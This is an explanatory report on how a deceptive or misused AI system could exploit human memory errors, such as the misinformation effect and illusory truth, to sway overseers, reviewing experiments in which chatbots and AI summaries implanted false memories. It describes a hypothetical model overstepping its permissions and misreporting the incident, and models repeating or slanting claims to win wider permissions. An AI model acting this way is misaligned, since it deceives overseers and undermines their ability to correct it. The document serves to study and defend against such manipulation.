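# How a deceptive AI system could exploit known weaknesses in human memory

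## Influence through memory and influence through argument

People misremember in systematic ways. Hearing an account of an event afterward alters what they recall of it, repeated claims begin to feel true, and people can remember a claim long after forgetting who made it. Psychologists have studied these errors for most of a century, mainly in relation to courtrooms, advertising and news. The errors also matter for artificial intelligence, because people now learn a good deal about the world, and about AI systems themselves, from text that AI systems write. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert survey of the evidence, estimates that hundreds of millions of people interact with AI-generated content each day. Some of them are overseers, who check an AI system's work or decide what it may do.

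A deceptive AI system, or a person using one to deceive, could try to change people's beliefs through argument or through memory. Argument-based persuasion gives people reasons, good or bad, which they weigh when they hear them. Memory-based manipulation alters what they recall, how familiar a claim feels to them, or where they think it came from. Studies of AI influence generally ask people what they believe just before and just after they read a model's text or talk with it, so they provide evidence mainly about argument. It is much less clear whether memory offers a separate route to influence, or how anyone would notice it being used.

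### Remembering as reconstruction

Psychologists divide remembering into three stages. Noba's textbook chapter *Memory (Encoding, Storage, Retrieval)* illustrates them with a guest who meets a woman named Lyn Goff at a party. During encoding, the guest learns her name and links it to her face. Storage is keeping that link over the following week, and retrieval is recalling the name when they meet again. The guest may fail to recall it, which is forgetting, or may greet a stranger as Lyn Goff, which is misremembering. Misremembering is harder for the guest to notice because nothing seems to be missing.

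In much of his 1932 book *Remembering*, the British psychologist Frederic Bartlett argued that people rebuild a memory each time they recall it, out of general knowledge, their present attitude and whatever details they have kept. The three stages can suggest instead that memories are stored and retrieved intact, like files in a cabinet. *Breaking from the Past* (Hirst, 2022) describes the best-known study behind Bartlett's conclusion. He had Cambridge students read a Native American folktale, *The War of the Ghosts*, then stopped them on the quad days or years later to ask what they remembered. They left things out, but they also added things, which lost files would not explain. Many set the tale on an island, though the story mentions none, and the "something black" that comes out of a character at the end often became foam at the mouth or vomit. Bartlett compared remembering to a tennis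 stroke, which a player produces from years of practice rather than from a stored copy of that stroke. His procedure was loose by modern standards, but Bergman and Roediger found the same pattern in 1999 with a stricter one.

The unreliability of memory is easy to overstate. Ost and Costall, in *Misremembering Bartlett*, argue that textbooks, and at times Bartlett himself, inflated the moderate finding that memory is more schematic than people admit into the claim that it is always unreliable. One of Bartlett's subjects recalled two proper names from the story about ten years after first being tested. Reconstruction is also often useful. Schechtman (2026), in *Defending the narrative self*, draws on research suggesting that people frequently do better with a picture distilled from many similar occasions than with an exact replay of one.

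People have little reason to check their memories, because memory is mostly right and feels much the same when it is wrong. This is more worrying for oversight than if memory were usually wrong, since people would then check everything.

The misinformation effect is the change in a person's memory of an event after they encounter a false account of it. For example, two colleagues attend the same meeting. A week later, one remarks that the director sounded angry, and the other, who noticed no anger at the time, now remembers an angry director. In *The history of an idea*, Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) list other people's memories, leading questions and media coverage among the everyday causes. According to *What the Neuroscience and Psychology of Magic Reveal about Misinformation*, some magicians use the effect by giving a slanted account of what happened on stage, so that spectators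 who later try to work out the method start from a false memory.

The illusory truth effect is the tendency to judge a claim as more true because one has encountered it before. A commuter who passes the same toothpaste poster every morning for a month may find its claim more believable than a rival's, although the poster offers no evidence. The usual explanation is that repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people partly take this ease, called processing fluency, as a sign of truth. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies and found a small average effect of 0.37 standard deviations.

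Source amnesia is remembering a claim while forgetting, or mistaking, where it came from. For example, someone might warn a friend off a restaurant because of a hygiene scandal they think they read about in the local paper, when the story was a neighbour's joke. This is a failure of source monitoring, the process by which people judge where a memory or belief came from. The leading theory, set out in *Monitoring what is real*, is that memories are not stored with a record of their origin, so people infer it from how the memory feels. Someone who remembers a news story as sounds without pictures will probably attribute it to the radio.

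### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) uses persuasion as the broadest term, covering any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour. Rational persuasion is one form of it. The persuader is open about the goal and relies on facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so the attempt succeeds only if the evidence stands up to the person's scrutiny. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens the person's capacity to reason, by exploiting mental shortcuts or misrepresenting information. Deception is a form of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. The paper treats coercion, which forcibly narrows a person's options, and nudging, which changes how the options are presented, as separate from persuasion.

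They also distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation always does process harm, even when it fails, because the attempt disregards the person's own deliberation. Outcome harm depends on whether the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that goes against their interests. So a model that led an overseer to a correct conclusion by tampering with the overseer's memory would still have done process harm.

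The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the boundary between manipulation and legitimate influence contentious. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts a definition by Ward and colleagues based on the influencing agent's conduct. An agent is persuading if it acts as though the claim it promotes is true, and deceiving otherwise. The definition avoids any dispute about whether a machine has beliefs in the human sense, and it allows for deception through true statements or strategic omission. But a system that acts on a false claim itself, and repeats the claim until its users believe it, would count as persuading them, however little reasoning they did.

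Memory-based manipulation spans categories in both schemes. The term covers influence on beliefs through memory, whether or not anyone intends it, so it is broader than manipulation in Akbulut and colleagues' sense. It needs a way to distinguish influence through memory from influence through argument.

### Would the belief survive the record?

If the person would still believe the claim after rereading the original record (the log, document or footage) and being reminded who made the claim, the belief rests on reasons they can inspect, and argument-based persuasion is the better description. If they would no longer believe it, the belief probably depended on a memory error.

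For the test to work, rereading must restore only what the person had already seen or heard. Otherwise, any new fact that changed someone's mind would count as evidence of a tampered memory.

Suppose a model tells an overseer that last night's backup succeeded, when it failed. The overseer hasn't seen the log and believes the model. This is plain deception and involves no memory error. The log would correct the belief, but only by giving the overseer new information. Reminding the overseer of the only evidence they had, the model's statement, would leave the belief unchanged. Now suppose the overseer read the log in the morning and saw the failure, heard the model's claim at noon, and a week later remembers that the backup worked. In this case, the same lie has worked through the misinformation effect.

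*Illusory implications* describes a proposal by the psychologist Gilbert that people believe any idea they entertain by default and can reject it only afterwards. If Gilbert is right, the overseer may never have evaluated the lie, and a reminder could dislodge it just by prompting the overseer to do so. Fluency accounts do not require people to be so credulous. Under either account, some beliefs may form without an argument or a change in memory, so the two kinds of influence do not cover every case.

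The same distinction applies to an honest summary with an accidental error. If an AI summary of a long meeting credits the decision to the wrong person, a reader who attended may come to remember it that way, while a reader who was not there only forms a false belief.

The influence of a vivid true story is harder to classify. A report on a hospital's triage software might contain a table of error rates and an account of one patient whose life the software saved. *Memory Manipulation* (Leung, 2026), an economic model of persuasion that changes what a person recalls but not the information they have, cites a relevant experiment by Graeber and colleagues. Statistics moved beliefs more than stories at first, but a day later people recalled the stories far more often, and the stories had kept more of their effect. A reader who remembers the patient but forgets the table will think better of the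 software than the report warrants, even though every sentence in it was true. Rereading the report would remind them of the table and weaken that belief, so the influence worked through memory. This seems to be the right description of how the influence works, though it is uncomfortable because it also applies to a lot of honest journalism. If the report had contained no table, rereading it would change nothing, and any complaint would be about what the report left out.

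Checking only whether an overseer still believes a claim after rereading the evidence is too coarse a test when the claim is true and often repeated. Suppose twenty status reports state that a model passed its safety evaluation, which it did, once. After rereading everything, the overseer still believes the claim but should be less confident in it, because nineteen of the twenty mentions added no evidence. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* recounts the experiment that first demonstrated the effect of repetition on belief, in which Hasher and colleagues found that repetition raised people's truth ratings of trivia statements whether or not the statements were true. Relying on familiarity is often sensible. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* argues that because people tend to seek out trustworthy company and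 reliable news, a claim they have met before is somewhat likelier to be true than one they have not. This argument fails when a single untrustworthy source controls the repetitions. A better test therefore measures how much the overseer's confidence falls on rereading, and treats that drop as the part that came from memory.

Rereading does not always undo an error, though. The continued influence effect is the lasting effect of a false claim on reasoning after it has been corrected. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness* describes the standard experiment. People read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused a warehouse fire, then read a correction, but still mention the liquids when asked what could have caused the explosions, even though their memory for the details of the event is intact. So a belief that persists after someone rereads the record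 may be sound or may only be resistant to correction. Telling the difference requires a comparison group that read the record but never saw the false claim. If the two groups still differ afterwards, something other than the record is supporting the belief.

### Three ways an AI system could cause such errors

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sorts the dangers of AI by which actor, if any, has bad intent, and this scheme also applies to influence through memory.

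- **A misaligned aim.** The model pursues something its developers did not intend. It oversteps its permissions one night, say, and writes the incident up so that its overseer will remember something milder.
- **A person's instruction.** A misused model does what someone with harmful aims tells it to do, such as putting a false claim in front of the same readers again and again.
- **A mistake.** The model gets a detail wrong without knowing it, and the reader later recalls the detail as fact.

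Shah and colleagues warn that real cases will often mix these. They also read "knowingly" very broadly, so that misalignment includes an "instinctive" bias that a model picked up in training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, current training on human feedback may reward models for manipulating users. A model could therefore acquire a habit of retelling events in the way users like to hear them, without any plan to do so, and on Shah and colleagues' reading that would probably count as misalignment.

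The false memory can be identical in all three cases, but the remedy differs. When there is no adversary, Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to greatly reduce the risk. An adversary, human or machine, can look for whatever the tests miss. Honest mistakes should also vary in direction, unless something in training biases them, whereas errors introduced to serve an aim should all favor that aim.

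### The threat, and what would make it false

Over weeks or months of contact with an overseer or a large public, a misaligned or misused model could repeat some claims, stop mentioning others, and slant its accounts of past events in one direction. People's memories of those events would drift toward the model's accounts. The repeated claims would come to feel like common knowledge, and people would forget that they came from the model. People would then rely on memory when deciding whether to widen the model's permissions or how to vote. They would never have weighed an argument and found it convincing, so someone who checks the model's arguments for flaws may find nothing wrong.

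The threat depends on every one of these steps. If overseers check the record before each important decision, altered memories will have much less influence. If the errors fade within days, or stay as small as the average repetition effect in the laboratory, they may rarely change a decision. If a model can cause errors but cannot control which ones, the result is random error, which is a nuisance for oversight but no use to a deceptive model. If ordinary arguments and lies work just as well, exploiting memory adds nothing, and defences against those arguments and lies would be enough.

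There are further reasons for doubt when the target is the general public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited systematic evidence that AI manipulation outside the laboratory is widespread, or that it works better than what humans write. Getting content in front of people often costs more than producing it, being wrong has more serious consequences in life than in an experiment, and competing sources weaken the influence of any one source. These reasons are weaker for an overseer, who already has the model's text on the screen and may have no other account of what it did overnight.

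## How false accounts change what people remember

The threat begins when someone else's account of an event changes how people remember it. Psychologists have tested this for fifty years, and since 2024 several groups have rerun the classic experiments with an AI system supplying the account. People often repeat the false version when asked what they saw. Researchers agree much less about what happens to the original memory, and the answer affects which defences could work.

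### The three-stage experiment

Most studies share a design that Brassil, O'Mahony and Greene describe in their systematic review, *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* (2024). Participants witness an event, usually on film, and read or hear an account that gets some details wrong. They then take a test on what they saw. People also make mistakes without being misled, so experimenters compare the results with those of participants who received no false details, or with participants' memory for details the account did not falsify. The difference in accuracy measures the misinformation effect.

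In 1974 the psychologist Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer showed students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed" into each other, or "collided", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted". "Smashed" drew the highest estimates. On its own this is weak evidence about memory, because someone wavering between 30 and 40 miles an hour may take the verb as a hint. In a second experiment, they waited a week and asked whether the students had seen any broken glass, though the film showed none. Of those who had heard "smashed", 32% said yes, compared with 14% of those who had heard "hit" and 12% of those who had not been asked about speed.

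A leading question can distort people's memory of a real event, and it can also add an object that was never there. In *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (1975), Loftus showed people a film and asked some of them how fast a white sports car was going when it passed the barn on a country road. The film had no barn. A week later, about 17% of these viewers reported having seen one, compared with under 3% of viewers whose question hadn't mentioned it. The question takes the barn for granted without asserting that it existed, while the viewer is busy thinking about speed.

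Three years later Loftus, David Miller and Helen Burns ran the experiments that most later work copies. According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), 1,242 people took part across five experiments and a pilot. They watched slides of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction, and some then received information that described a stop sign as a yield sign, or the reverse. The false detail distorted memory more when it came just before the test than when it came straight after the slides, probably because the memory of the sign had faded by then and fewer people noticed a conflict. Someone who reads a summary of last week's events shortly before making a decision is in the same position as the people who received the false detail late.

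### What becomes of the original memory

Suppose someone saw a stop sign, later read an account that called it a yield sign, and now says it was a yield sign. The account may have altered the stored memory, so the person can no longer recall the stop sign. Or it may have blocked the memory, so the yield sign comes to mind first but the right prompt would still bring back the stop sign. It may also have changed nothing in memory. Perhaps the person never noticed the sign, or remembers it but trusts the account more.

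Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued in 1985 that the usual test cannot show whether a false account changes people's memories or only sways those who don't remember the original detail. Suppose 100 people saw a stop sign and 40 remember it. Asked to choose between "stop" and "yield", those 40 answer correctly and the other 60 guess, so about 70 get it right. Now suppose 100 similar people are given an account that mentions a yield sign, and half of the 60 who remember no sign go along with it. Those 30 answer wrongly, the other 30 guess, and the 40 who remember the stop sign still answer correctly, so about 55 get it right. The account lowers the number of correct answers by about 15 without changing anyone's memory of the stop sign.

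McCloskey and Zaragoza's modified test leaves the false detail out of the answer options. Participants might see a man with a hammer, read that he had a screwdriver, and then choose between a hammer and a wrench. They can't choose the screwdriver, and those who never noticed the hammer guess as they would have without the false account. Misled participants should therefore do worse than controls only if the account altered or blocked their memory of the hammer. Across six experiments they did only slightly worse, scoring 72% against 75% for the controls. On the standard test, which includes the false detail as an option, the scores were 37% and 72%.

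Payne, Toglia and Anastasi pooled later studies in 1994 and found a small deficit on the modified test too. False accounts therefore do seem to impair some memories, though far fewer than the standard test suggests. There is also evidence for the gap-filling explanation. Brassil and colleagues report that people accept more misinformation when something divided their attention during the event, which would have kept them from taking in the detail.

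Other explanations don't require the original memory to be missing or damaged. In the source-monitoring account, people remember both details but mistake a memory of reading about the yield sign for a memory of seeing it. Fuzzy-trace theory holds that people store the gist of an event (the thief had a tool) separately from its exact details (the tool was a screwdriver), and readily accept a false detail that fits the gist. *Misinformation resistance in memory reports of one instance of a repeated event* (Smołka and Rubínová, 2026) summarises an analysis by Hartmut Blank and Céline Launay, who add that participants may misunderstand the test. Because the experimenter presented the account as accurate, participants may report what they now believe happened instead of what they remember of the event itself.

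Each explanation is probably right about some people in some experiments. Whichever one applies, an overseer who reports the wrong version may act on it, but the remedy differs. If the original memory survives, a good reason to distrust the account may be enough to bring it back. An overseer who has lost the memory, or who never noticed the detail, needs to check the record.

### How large the effect is

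Smołka and Rubínová recently measured how false details affected memory in 298 Polish adults. Each participant watched four short videos of undercover surveillance missions, all with the same general plot, and then a recording of a supposed fellow agent describing the first mission. The agent repeated some details correctly, mentioned some only vaguely and got others wrong. On a multiple-choice test, participants answered about 59% of questions correctly when the agent had given a false detail and about 67% otherwise. Psychologists by convention call a difference of this size a medium effect (partial eta squared of 0.06).

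However, most of that gap came from the agent's accurate statements. Participants got about 73% right on details the agent had repeated correctly and about 62% on those it had left vague. Compared with the vague details, the false ones lowered accuracy by only two or three points, but they changed which wrong answers people gave. Participants who would otherwise have confused one mission with another often chose the agent's version. This change could be more useful to a deceptive model than the drop in accuracy, because deception requires errors that favor a particular account.

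The effect is often larger for a single event. In *False Memory ≠ False Memory*, Ost, Blank and colleagues (2013) showed 120 students security footage of an armed robbery at a jeweller's. The students then read false details in a written statement or heard them from an actor in a group discussion. On a multiple-choice test, they gave the false answer about 20 percentage points more often for details they had been misled about. In free recall, the difference was about 10 points. The written statement misled students more than the actor did.

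### One kind of false memory barely predicts another

Ost and colleagues also tested whether some people are generally prone to false memories. Between the footage and the final tests, the same students studied lists of related words, such as "bed", "rest" and "awake". The words on each list were all related to a word that was left out, in this case "sleep". Students later recognised 68% of these missing words as ones they had studied, compared with 3% of unrelated new words. But students who made this error more often were no more likely to accept false details about the robbery. Across 30 comparisons between the two kinds of error, the average correlation was −0.01, and none was statistically significant.

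Noisy measures can hide a real correlation, so Ost and colleagues checked the reliability of their measures, which averaged a little over 0.5 for each kind of error. By the standard formula, the expected correlation is the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities, here about 0.55. A true correlation of 0.5 would therefore have appeared as roughly 0.28. With 120 people, an average correlation of almost exactly zero is hard to reconcile with a true correlation that large.

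This is probably because the errors arise differently. The students supply the word "sleep" from their own associations and don't notice that they did. A false detail about a robbery comes from someone else, and whether a person accepts it depends partly on how much they trust that account over their own recollection. To form a memory of a childhood event that never happened, a person has to build an entire episode. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) cites a reanalysis of eight studies of such memories, with 423 participants, in which about 30% formed the false memory.

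A high rate of false memories in one kind of experiment is poor evidence of a high rate in another, and a good score on one memory test would not show that an overseer is safe from false accounts. Brassil and colleagues note that even people who can recall almost every day of their lives are susceptible. Age makes a more consistent difference, with adults over 65 more susceptible than younger ones.

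### When a chatbot asks the questions

The experiment by Chan and colleagues closely follows Loftus's 1975 design. They showed 200 people a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery, had them play Pac-Man for another two and a half minutes, and divided them into four groups of 50. The control group skipped the questioning. A survey group filled in a form with 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which assumed something false, for example that the robbers had come by car when they had walked. Another group answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot, presented as an AI police interviewer. The last group's interviewer was a generative chatbot, which used the language model GPT-4 to comment on their answers.

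Everyone then rated 25 statements about the video on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes", and did so again a week later. Any rating on the "yes" side for one of the five false details counted as a false memory.

| Group in the experiment by Chan and colleagues | False details accepted the same day | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
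| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are the average share of the five details that people in each group accepted. People in the generative group accepted an average of 1.82 of the five, or 36.4%. The paper sometimes describes the 36.4% as a share of users, which would be a different finding.

The scripted chatbot did not differ significantly from the survey, so moving the questions into a chat window made no clear difference, but GPT-4's comments on people's answers did. The researchers had instructed GPT-4 to confirm any answer that fitted a false detail, usually with some elaboration. It was also instructed to tell people who resisted that their answer did not fit the evidence or what most people had said. One participant was unsure that any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match the records, and the participant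 later reported seeing the tattoo.

As the abstract reports, false memories in the generative chatbot group remained constant over the week. But they nearly doubled in the control group, so the gap between the two shrank from 25.6 percentage points to 16.4. Chan and colleagues attribute the control group's rise to source-monitoring errors. The first round of test questions may have contributed, because it introduced control participants to the tattoo and the car. The generative chatbot's lead over the plain survey also fell by about half, from 14.8 points to 7.6. On these figures, the chatbot's effect lasts at least a week, but much of its advantage over milder forms of suggestion may fade within that time.

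Chan and colleagues also report that the generative chatbot roughly doubled people's confidence in their false memories, but their scoring makes this hard to interpret. Accepted details scored from 1 to 3 depending on how sure the person was, yet the control group averaged 0.475, so rejected details must have been counted as zeros. A group with more false memories would then score higher even if its members were no more confident.

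### Conversation against summary

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested people's memory of an article rather than a robbery, which is closer to how people use AI systems at work. After reading the article, 180 participants did nothing further, read an honest or a misleading summary, or discussed the article with an honest or a misleading chatbot. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more. According to a web article about the study, also titled *Slip through the chat*, a false memory was 2.92 times as likely after talking with the misleading chatbot as after reading the original alone.

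This seems to conflict with Ost and colleagues' finding that a written statement had a stronger effect than a live conversation, but the conversations differed. In that study, an actor slipped a few rehearsed sentences into a group discussion, where the others could ignore them, while a chatbot has the user's whole attention and responds to everything the user types. Conversation itself may therefore matter less than how often the false detail comes up and whether the person has to engage with it. Neither study varied these two factors separately.

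### Edited photographs and video

False images can also change what people remember. For *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), Pattie Maes and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab tested 200 people in four groups of 50. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *研究发现：AI可篡改人类记忆，植入从未发生的虚假事件* (2026), the materials were 24 ordinary photographs of subjects such as weddings, city streets and races. After a break, the control group saw the same photographs again. The second group saw versions in which AI had changed people's expressions or added soldiers or signs of climate change. The third saw AI-generated videos made from the original photographs, and the fourth saw videos made from the edited ones. The edited images increased false memories of the originals. Videos made from edited images had the strongest effect, producing false memories at about twice the control group's rate.

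An earlier experiment in the journal *PLOS One* suggests that realistic fakes are not especially dangerous to memory. Popular Science's *Deepfake videos may be convincing enough to create false memories* reports that researchers at University College Cork showed nearly 440 people deepfaked clips, some from film remakes that do not exist, and about half formed a false memory of the film. Plain written descriptions of the invented remakes were just as effective at creating false memories.

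### Summaries with a wrong detail

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) found the largest effect so far in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, which reused the stop sign and the yield sign. They first tested the accuracy of AI summaries by having ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarise two 25-second animations of a car hitting a pedestrian, five times per animation, with instructions to be factual and neutral. SmarterArticles reports that all 20 summaries contained errors, between 7 and 21 each, and that 19 did not mention the collision. The test used only one prompt and two models, one of them a low-cost version, so it can't establish an error rate for AI summaries in general.

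In the memory experiment, participants watched one of the animations and came back 24 to 48 hours later to read a summary of it. They then answered 12 questions with two options each. When the summary named the sign shown in the animation, 83.6% of participants chose that sign, but when it named the wrong one, only 44.8% chose correctly, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. Participants still remembered the scene in general, since 96.6% knew whether it took place by day or at night. Press accounts give the sample as either 331, the number who completed both sessions, or 328, the number of those who also passed the attention checks.

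The researchers, not the models, introduced the error that distorted people's memories. They took AI-written summaries, removed sentences that would have revealed the sign, and inserted text from other AI summaries so that the sign was wrong. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a wrong detail in AI-style prose. The models' own most striking failure was leaving out the collision, and the study did not test how that omission affects memory.

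The 38.8-point gap combines the benefit of an accurate summary with the harm of a misleading one. A rough calculation separates them. Suppose a share *m* of readers answered with whatever sign the summary named, and the rest answered from memory with accuracy *a*. Then *m* + (1 − *m*)*a* = 0.836 for the accurate summary and (1 − *m*)*a* = 0.448 for the misleading one, which gives *m* = 0.388 and *a* ≈ 0.73. On these assumptions, the misleading summary lowered accuracy from 73% to 45%, a loss of 28 points, and the accurate one raised it by about 10. If readers were more willing to follow a summary that agreed with their memory than one that contradicted it, as seems likely, the loss was smaller than 28 points, though it would still be large for one sentence.

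Sim and colleagues told some participants that an AI had written the summary and others that a person had. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), neither this label nor participants' trust in AI or familiarity with it made a difference. That is worrying for anyone who hopes that labels will protect readers, and it also counts against the idea that AI text affects memory more than human-written text does.

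### How far the laboratory results reach

The experiment by Chan and colleagues most closely resembles deliberate manipulation, because the researchers instructed the chatbot to mislead. It shows what a chatbot can do under instruction, but not how often one would mislead people unprompted. The experiment also did not include a human interviewer giving the same feedback. Earlier studies found that confirmation from an interviewer strengthens false memories, so a person might have been as effective as GPT-4. Some of the chatbot's influence may also have come from deception without a change in memory, since a witness falsely told by a police system that the records show a tattoo has a reason to answer yes even without remembering one.

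Participants may also have been trying to be helpful. In nearly every study, the false account comes from the experimenter, and people reasonably assume that an experimenter's summary is correct. Cover stories hide the purpose of the study but don't remove this assumption. Sim and colleagues' critical question offered the stop sign and the yield sign together, as in the standard test, so their result cannot show whether the original memory survived. A modified test like McCloskey and Zaragoza's would help show how much of the AI effect is deference.

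Experimenters often deliberately choose details that are easy to miss, such as a road sign or a tattoo. Ost and colleagues, for example, used only details that between 30% and 80% of people in a trial run had remembered, since a detail that everyone or no one remembers leaves little room for an effect. Smołka and Rubínová mention an experiment that targeted more memorable parts of an event and found little suggestibility. An overseer probably won't forget that a system deleted a database, but could misremember whether it asked permission first, which is sometimes the detail that matters.

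False accounts can also distort memories of vivid, upsetting events. Sharma, Spearing and colleagues (2024), in *Distress reactions and susceptibility to misinformation for an analogue trauma event*, showed 243 people a graphic film of a fatal car crash. They introduced false details, including how one of the passengers died, and found a strong misinformation effect. The effect was smaller in more distressed viewers because they remembered the accurately repeated details less well, not because they resisted the false ones better. In all the experiments described here, participants had nothing to lose by trusting the summary, whereas someone about to sign off on a report might stop and check it.

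There is little evidence on how long memory errors caused by AI last. Chan and colleagues ran a delayed test (one given days or weeks after exposure), while Sim and colleagues tested participants in the same session in which they read the summary. Research without AI suggests that such errors do not quickly disappear. Ost and colleagues found that the misinformation effect was no weaker after a week.

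### What warnings achieve

A warning can come before the false account, while people are reading it, or afterwards. Researchers have studied late warnings most, because a witness has usually heard other people's versions before anyone can intervene. In a 2014 meta-analysis, Blank and Launay found that late warnings cut the misinformation effect to less than half its usual size on average. Warnings worked best when researchers explained the experiment's real purpose and told people that the account contained planted errors. This supports the view that the original memory often survives, since an explanation could not restore a lost memory.

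Vaguer warnings are less effective. Before the test, half of Smołka and Rubínová's participants read a short notice saying that people's reports can contain mistakes and that they should rely on their own memory of the first mission. The notice had no significant effect on how often they reported false details in their own words. On the multiple-choice test, it reduced their acceptance of details that had appeared in none of the videos from about 25% to 16%, but it did not reduce their acceptance of false details from the other missions. It did not increase the number of correct answers on any test, and people who rejected the agent's version often could not give the correct one.

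Smołka and Rubínová suggest that the missions were too alike for the warning to work. Their participants had to remember which mission a detail came from as well as whether they had seen it at all. Much ordinary work is similarly repetitive, and someone who reads similar logs every morning might easily accept a detail from Tuesday's run as Monday's. But warnings can also fail when there is only one event to remember. Ost and colleagues gave half their student participants a moderately strong spoken warning before the one-week test, and it made no difference.

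Warnings can also make people reject true details because they appeared in the distrusted account. Psychologists call this the tainted truth effect. Smołka and Rubínová found it in only one of their two analyses, and only on the multiple-choice test. An overseer who responded to every warning by discounting everything a model had reported would avoid some false memories but would also ignore accurate information.

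Intervening earlier is appealing because readers who expect errors can compare the account with their memory while the memory is fresher. Brassil and colleagues report that drawing attention to misinformation as people encounter it reduces its effect. For AI text, most evidence on advance warnings concerns belief rather than memory. Tech Policy Press' *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods* describes a meta-analysis by the International Panel on the Information Environment, in which telling people beforehand how AI systems make errors lowered the credibility of false claims by 0.17 to 0.43 standard deviations. A reader could find a claim less credible and still misremember the event it describes. The AI label that Sim and colleagues used was weaker than such a warning because it identified AI as the author but didn't mention errors.

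Giving readers something to do appears more promising. In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026) had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report on it. False details in the report impaired their memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Some participants actively looked for errors in the report, and others watched police body-camera footage. Both safeguards reduced these effects. The paper describes the safeguards as largely effective, but the same group's conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*, reports only partial protection.

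Searching for errors works only if readers still remember enough to spot them. Footage doesn't depend on their memory, so it can also help people who have lost their original memory or never formed one, if the camera recorded the detail in question.

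## Why repeated claims come to seem true

People never witnessed most of what they believe, for example that a model passed its safety tests or that a supplier is unreliable. They can't check such claims against their own memories, as they could a false account of a meeting they attended. Repetition alone can make them believe these claims more, which is known as the illusory truth effect.

In the illusory truth effect, people believe a claim more after it is repeated, although the repetition carries no new information. The effect is easy to confuse with the mere exposure effect, which the psychologist Robert Zajonc described in 1968 and which concerns liking. A song may grow on someone after a week of airplay without changing anything they believe. The illusory truth effect also differs from learning from agreement. If three engineers who haven't spoken to each other report the same fault,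 the third report is real evidence, and a manager who ignored it would be reasoning badly.

*Susceptibility to Influence of Large Language Models* (Griffin, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2023) reports an online experiment with 1,000 people that separated the effect of repetition on belief from its effect on liking. Participants rated statements such as "Death Metal is very popular in Finland" for truth, interest, importance or cheerfulness. They then rated a mix of old and new statements on the same scales. Repetition made statements seem truer, but no more interesting, important or cheerful.

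### The size of the effect

*That's just like, your opinion, man* recounts the 1977 experiment that first demonstrated the effect. Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to judge the truth of plausible but obscure statements in three sessions, two weeks apart. The statements included a true one, that lithium is the lightest metal, and a false one, that the capybara (a rodent) is the largest marsupial. Some statements were repeated in every session. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* (Hassan and Barber, 2021) reports that truth ratings of the repeated statements rose with each session, by similar amounts for true and false ones.

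In 2010 Alice Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies from the first three decades of this research. The effect was 0.53 standard deviations when they compared repeated statements with new ones in the same test, and 0.39 when they compared people's ratings of the same statement before and after repetition. The 2026 meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues covers more than three times as many studies, with 31,184 participants in total. It also corrects for possible publication bias, since an earlier review had found that 96% of published studies reported a significant effect. The corrected estimate is 0.37, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.30 to 0.44. Roughly, this means a repeated statement picked at random would get a higher rating than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

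Results vary widely around the average. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.41 for trivia and similar statements but only 0.17 for news headlines, perhaps because readers are warier of headlines, or because the headlines researchers chose were less evenly balanced between believable and unbelievable. The effect for a claim in an AI system's status report is probably somewhere in between, because the claim is as obscure as trivia to most readers, but they have more reason to care whether it is true.

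### Ease as a sign of truth

Most psychologists attribute the effect to processing fluency, the ease with which people take in a statement. People have learned to trust this ease because easily understood statements have often turned out to be true, and they tend not to notice when it comes from having read the statement before. According to *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, they miss this because people are more sensitive to their feelings than to what caused them.

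The best evidence for this account comes from experiments that vary how easy statements are to process without repeating them. People rate statements as truer when they appear in a readable typeface or are spoken in an easily understood accent. Researchers have also reversed the effect by teaching people, through examples, to associate ease with falsehood. This training should make no difference if repetition simply created beliefs.

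Christian Unkelbach and Sarah Rom proposed an alternative, the referential theory, in 2017. It describes memory as a network of linked concepts. A statement such as "The zipper was invented in Norway" links two concepts that most people have never connected. Each reading strengthens the link, and a well-connected statement seems true. The two accounts are compatible, because a stronger link would also make the statement easier to process. But the referential theory gives meaning a larger role. If two statements mention the same things but relate them inconsistently, ease of processing alone may not make them seem truer.

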